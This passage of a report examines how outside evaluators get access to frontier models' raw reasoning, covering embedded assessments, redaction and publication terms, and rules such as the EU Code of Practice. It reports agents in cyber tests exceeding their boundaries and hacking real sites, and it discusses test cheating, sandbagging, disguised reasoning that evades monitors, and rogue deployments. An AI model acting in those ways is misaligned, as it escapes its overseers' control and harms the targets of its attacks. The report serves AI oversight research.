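| Nov. 2026 | OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals | Not confirmed | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers | — |
| From Dec. 2026 | OpenAI | Transluce | A handful of models | Yes | Internal alignment tests, past transcripts | Six weeks |

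### Early tests of o1 and o3

METR tested o1-preview in partnership with OpenAI, and Apollo Research tested o1. It isn't clear that either could read the raw reasoning. METR's list of its evaluations gives only the date and the partnership. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions reasoning access only for GPT-5, calling it an "increased transparency step". That wording suggests earlier testers usually had less access.

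More is known about o3, because OpenAI answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. METR measured how well the model could work on its own and whether it cheated to get high scores. Apollo Research looked for scheming and strategic deception. Testers received early versions of o3 and the launch candidates, and at least one tester had a helpful-only model or something equivalent. They could send more queries than the public, up to a cap. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

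The survey covered filters, helpful-only models, fine-tuning and access to a model's internal workings, but its list of access levels did not include raw reasoning. A developer could therefore choose one of the higher levels even if its testers saw only summaries of the reasoning. This omission matters more for tests of deception than for tests of chemistry knowledge, for example.

The short schedule made it harder for testers to compensate for any lack of access to the model's reasoning. A monitor without that access needs more clean runs to support the same claim, and testers with a query cap and less than three weeks may not be able to complete them.

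### Reasoning access from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave external testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, shared some of its own test results, and turned off data retention where necessary. Testers of cybersecurity and biological risks could use models with and without safeguards. OpenAI writes that "several other organizations" received the chain of thought, which helped them look for sandbagging and scheming that might not otherwise be visible.

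This account suggests that OpenAI gave testers access based on what they were testing. People testing dangerous abilities got weaker safeguards, and people testing for deception got the reasoning. A red-teamer who wants to know why a jailbreak failed needs to see the model's reasoning while its safeguards are on, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone getting that access. UK AISI came close in 2025, but it could read the reasoning of the safety monitors rather than that of the model itself.

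By default, OpenAI gives testers models intended for public release. It provides more access, under stricter security, when a test requires it. Testers can easily explain in advance why they need raw reasoning to test for sandbagging. The need is harder to explain for a failure that nobody expects, and testers without the reasoning may never find the evidence that would justify asking for it.

METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR, the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. They also gave METR part of the fourth level of access, which includes facts about training. METR had a similar combination of access for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

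METR published a list of what OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some safeguards. It also received API access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. It is unclear from the list whether the reasoning access covered the railfree version.

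Even this would not be enough to tell whether a better-behaved future model had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. METR believes a traditional pre-release test cannot answer that question, because answering it would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

Some outsiders review a developer's evidence instead of testing the model themselves. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked reviewers to examine its method for estimating how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. The reviewers saw records of the tests over several weeks. Repeating the experiments would have required computing infrastructure that few organizations outside the major developers have. METR has done similar work for Anthropic since at least October 2025, when it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. METR (2026) received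 an unredacted copy of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. Reviewers can find gaps in this evidence, but the developer has chosen which experiments to run.

### Four companies' internal models

The widest sharing of raw reasoning so far was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether AI agents inside leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published it in May.

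Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft a week before publication. The companies could withdraw or ask for redactions during the process, but they had no right to approve the public report.

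METR organized the evidence around means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, it drew on incidents the companies had reported publicly or privately, cheating it saw in its own tests, and the incentives training created. Opportunity depended on whether the companies' monitoring and security would stop an agent that tried.

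METR also investigated whether the reasoning was informative, since access to it was only useful if it was. The companies gave METR information about how they had built the models, and METR concluded from it that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of dependent steps without writing them down. It tested performance without reasoning on four benchmarks, since a model that does well without written reasoning could also plan without leaving a record. It also ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

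An outsider with ordinary API access could reproduce only some of this. They could not examine the design of an unreleased model, and they could test a public model without reasoning only if the provider lets customers turn reasoning off, which Anthropic no longer allows for its newest models.

METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements do not rule out unintentional training, which is an important gap given the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic.

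The report concludes that internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments in that period, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The favorable finding on monitoring may also have soon become outdated, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable in September.

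METR therefore designed the process for companies to repeat periodically, whether or not they are about to release a model. This lets an assessor examine models that staff already use but customers may not see for months. METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its website lists a risk assessment covering August to October.

### Government institutes

The US and UK governments' institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US institute tested o3's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The UK institute tested those areas, chemistry and the model's ability to act autonomously, and examined an early version of the safeguards.

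For its 2025 work on biological safeguards, UK AISI had access to OpenAI's internal policy guidance and to test configurations built for the institute. The US institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, and then red-teamed the released version.

Companies may give a government institute different levels of access in the same study. Souly and colleagues at UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.1 and two other Claude models but not of GPT-5. When the institute later replayed the Mythos 5 incident, it had raw reasoning for every model it analyzed, including Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested in partnership with Anthropic in September. METR's list of evaluations does not show whether METR could read that model's raw reasoning.

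### After the cyber-testing incidents

In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, the agents that attacked real targets had internet access to download tools, and the institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's boundaries. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with real services and exposed a test server to the public internet. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

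The security company Irregular reported another incident in tests it had meant to isolate from the internet. A configuration error gave the models a connection, and the invented name of a target happened to match that of a real website. A model broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

UK AISI stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. Irregular paused its evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment. On August 4, OpenAI announced that it would review how it identifies risky evaluations and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting.

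This was a plan for a review, so it does not show which rules OpenAI eventually adopted. The plan would not restrict access to raw reasoning, but stricter isolation could exclude small groups that can't afford secure test environments, even if their work involves no cyberattacks. OpenAI could avoid this by applying the strictest requirements only to tests with internet access or reduced safeguards.

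Access to records of incidents grew at about the same time. Over several days in July, OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done. They focused on July 7 to 13.

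Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this kind of incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside testers had often received only the final version, shortly before its release. Some of the most serious risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and they depend partly on whether the company's monitors cover all of that use.

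### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works within a developer's own systems, often in its offices. METR tried a limited form of this twice in 2026, to test how well two companies monitored their internal agents. METR (2026) describes the exercise at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent three weeks on the company's monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to internal information and help from staff. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they report that they had access to the company's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

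In September, leading developers promised outsiders greater, employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The document warns that the arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

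Anthropic's arrangement with METR began the following month. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. It says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

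EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That probably includes raw reasoning, since assessing the risks of Claude models would be difficult without it. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

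OpenAI chose a larger number of narrower projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject and list of permitted resources.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Their aim, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to learn whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Their access in the first stage includes unreleased models, versions saved during training, some training data, and records of what the monitors flagged. If all six work full time, the project will take 24 person-months, or about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 working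 days for the Hugging Face investigation.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misaligned behavior that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Finding such cases is the main difficulty in estimating a monitor's recall. METR will have records of both the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring, so it can search the attempts that nobody flagged. It will set its own priorities within the chosen run.

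Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest published statement about access to reasoning. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff were to work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They were also to review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They could ask for more access, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. This is far more than the conversations Transluce had to rely on when it studied o3.

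Goodfire, which studies the computations inside neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. Internal measurements could supplement a model's raw reasoning when the text doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

These projects fall short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than his promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators but also says they fall short of the promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

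Transluce's narrower access matters less for studying reasoning than for judging the whole company, because Transluce can learn a great deal about the transcripts it receives without seeing OpenAI's entire codebase. But the transcripts cover only "select" tests and a "handful" of models, so it remains unclear whether the missing ones would have looked worse, which an OpenAI employee could check.

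### Testers without an arrangement

Most people who test commercial models have only the public API. They begin after the model's release and can't switch off the safeguards. But their access doesn't end after two or three weeks, and they can choose their own questions. Researchers with only this access found several of the jailbreaks described earlier.

METR tested DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025 and other DeepSeek and Qwen models in June, all without the companies' involvement. R1's reasoning was already public, but a tester working without the developer's cooperation still lacks the developer's answers to questions about training.

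In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers, xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous abilities before releasing its model. METR reports that xAI has given it access and free usage, but lists no evaluation done in partnership with the company. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it had commissioned outside tests, then wrote that it intended to share its model with certain organizations. It preferred not to name them, so no one else can assess their access.

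Google and Meta gave METR their models' raw reasoning for the Frontier Risk Report, but neither appears to have announced embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also names Amazon as a partner in its pilot risk assessments, though Amazon did not take part in the February and March exercise. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, do not appear to have published any such arrangement with a named outside tester.

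## The terms of access and what they allow a tester to vouch for

If an evaluator reads thousands of pages of raw reasoning and finds nothing alarming, the public has only the evaluator's word for it. How far readers can rely on that word depends on the terms of access. The evaluator must be able to see the relevant evidence, check that it is authentic and complete, and publish conclusions the developer dislikes without losing access. If the developer could have blocked a reassuring report, readers cannot tell whether the developer would have allowed an alarming one.

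### Approval before publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester may use the work for noncommercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't publicly available on the proposed publication date, so results from a version that is never released could stay confidential. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract terms are also confidential, so a tester may need permission to disclose them.

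OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to make sure they are factually accurate. Both are reasonable aims, since a tester could reveal a training method or misdescribe the version it tested. But a developer can correct errors by commenting on a draft, so it doesn't need the power to stop publication.

METR published its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under such terms, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve both. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential material and not judge its conclusions about risk. It says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

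This right matters especially for raw reasoning. METR may freely publish the parts of an evaluation that depend only on now-public information. Once a model is on sale, that would cover most findings from its answers, but not findings from its raw reasoning, which customers still can't see. The developer can therefore keep evidence from raw reasoning out of the report more easily than other evidence, even though it is what outsiders most need a tester to describe.

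OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report did lead to cuts of this kind. METR's Lucas Sato listed them in an online discussion: some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of the assurance checklist, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. They still left readers with less of the reasoning to check METR's interpretation against.

Few people inside METR can check such work either. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets and probably makes companies more willing to share them, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake.

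### Silent exit

METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, since none of the four participating companies could veto the public version. But a company could withdraw for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal, so readers cannot know whether any company besides the four named in the report took part and then withdrew.

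When a company leaves an assessment without public notice, the industry can look safer than it is. Suppose eight companies join and two have a serious problem. If one of those two leaves, the published report covers seven companies, only one of which has a problem. The rate appears to be one in seven instead of one in four, even if every statement in the report is true.

The companies could also redact or anonymize their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

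METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

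### Access after bad news

A company that cannot veto a report may still be able to end the evaluator's access after publication. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its regulator over a critical report, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

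Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Payment is less of a problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it model access and free usage. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access, and losing it could end the evaluator's work on the company's unreleased models.

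METR has published at least one finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, though it is a mild test because METR accepted the main conclusion. A finding that Anthropic should stop using a model would be a much harder test.

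### Publication rights inside the companies

The embedded evaluators who started work in late 2026 have clearer publication rights than earlier testers. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, and Transluce has published its own.

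| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
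| Other limits | METR cannot reveal redacted material when it comments | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

As written, Anthropic's terms are the most generous. Сизов's examples of redactable material do not include raw reasoning, so METR may be able to quote it unless a passage reveals something that is on the list. At OpenAI, raw reasoning would presumably count as non-public information.

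Under the rule on staff conversations, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a training run penalized suspicious reasoning, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers might still not know what information is missing.

Transluce will report which of its requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it can compare them with what the public was told. This is a useful check on redactions, although the committee belongs to the foundation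 that oversees OpenAI.

Even with a right to publish, an evaluator may not be able to show its evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

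Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

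For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the table. METR began the work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms. Readers will need future reports to judge whether the new terms lead to fewer redactions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a further reason to publish evidence along with conclusions. Researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good result on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but evaluators are still working out what their rules should be. If only a few evaluators can see the evidence, other researchers cannot help improve the methods.

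### What testers take on trust

A tester who works through an API receives whatever text the developer's servers send. The tester usually cannot prove that this text is the complete raw reasoning, or that it came from the model customers will use. There is no sign that any developer has doctored the reasoning it gave to testers, but an honest mistake can also invalidate a test.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to such a mistake. METR received an early version on November 4, 2025, and a second version on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second version was final, but warned it the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR learned about the bug only through this warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. The published results date from after the warning, except where METR says they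 concern the early version.

METR also had to accept that OpenAI might keep a record of any test in which the reasoning was visible, because that access came without a zero-retention guarantee. A tester in this position may have to choose between reading the reasoning and keeping its tests secret from the developer.

METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers to its assurance checklist for this model. OpenAI stated that:

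- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities;
- no direct training pressure had led the model to hide or disguise misaligned reasoning;
- the abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results;
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
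- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR writes that it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. If the statement about training pressure were false, only some of METR's findings would still hold.

| METR's finding | What would remain if training had taught the model to disguise its reasoning |
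|---|---|
| A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes | A record of what the model did, but possibly an underestimate of what it could do |
| 14 confirmed cases of cheating | All 14, though the model might have hidden others better |
| No sign of sandbagging in the reasoning | The observation, but little reason to infer that the model was not sandbagging |
| Sophisticated sabotage unlikely | Only the argument that the model was too unreliable on long tasks |
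| Low risk from further development over six months | A weaker case, based on past trends and other test scores |

The sandbagging result would be weakened most. With 51 clean transcripts and a monitor that catches 79% of cases, the 95% upper bound on visible sandbagging was about 7%. If training had reduced the monitor's recall to 10%, the bound would rise to 57%. With recall below about 6%, there would be no useful bound, because a model that sandbagged in every transcript would still have more than a 5% chance of going unnoticed.

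The conclusion about low risk is better supported, because METR also relied on its experience with earlier models and on other benchmarks. But OpenAI supplied some of those benchmark scores as well as the statement about the expected trend, so this other evidence is not fully independent for a reader whose main worry is that OpenAI might be wrong about its own model. Outsiders can repeat public benchmarks once the model is on sale, but they would still have trouble detecting whether it deliberately did badly.

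OpenAI's statement could also be sincere but wrong. In 2026, OpenAI discovered only after training that graders had accidentally seen some models' reasoning. The statement covers only "direct" pressure, so it would not rule out habits that a model picked up from the outputs of older models.

Checking the claim that METR had to assume would require training records. For Apollo's pilot, OpenAI has promised the team records of interventions during training. If those records are complete, Apollo can test the claim.

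### Reviewing a developer's argument

An evaluator can also read the private version of a developer's safety argument and look for weak steps. METR (2026) did this for the sabotage risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It found the reasoning less convincing because several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

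METR's main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's alignment tests would have detected a problem, since Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognized the tests. METR also pointed to some minor misaligned behavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended further work on evaluation awareness and on misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

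METR was also more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to release the model would have had that evidence. It is also weaker evidence about subtle sabotage inside Anthropic than about harm that customers would notice.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revision that Anthropic sent on March 3. METR also published its review of the February 11 version, and recommends that review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews lets readers see METR's criticisms of the original. Otherwise, a developer could hide the first draft's weaknesses by revising the report before anyone published a review.

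Private material can also show where a company tells evaluators something different from what it tells the public. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the overall effect plausibly did exceed two. METR used private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

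METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that, for an earlier risk report, METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. An evaluator with this much information can judge whether the redactions hide a serious weakness in the argument, but it cannot find a fact that the company has not noticed. The error that exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to its reward function went undetected for a long time, so even an unredacted report written during that time would not have mentioned it.

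### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring access to raw reasoning. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable released models. That access includes the models' "chains-of-thought" and versions with the fewest safeguards.

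Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and ordinarily may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts. But the commitment applies to models already on the market, with an exception for models that a company can show are similarly safe to an existing one. Companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the word "adequate" is open to interpretation. Meta declined to sign the Code.

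California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require them to give evaluators access, and a developer could comply by reporting that it involved none. The law does not mention raw reasoning.

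SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This might deter a developer from knowingly making a false claim about its training, but it would not help a tester who relied on a developer's honest mistake.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", wording that does not specify what the auditors may see. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI says its narrower embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. A company could therefore keep the pledge while giving its auditors much less access than Anthropic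 has given METR.

Evaluators have begun to set their own standards. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. METR now states in its reports whether a company used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Apollo calls the right to make such disclosures "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

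OpenAI has also recommended what outside evaluators should report, including the version tested, its safeguards, the number of attempts, and any checks for cheating or sandbagging. The list does not include whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, although OpenAI says it provides raw reasoning when evaluators need it to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. An evaluator could follow the list and report finding no sandbagging without saying whether it had looked at the reasoning or only at the answers.
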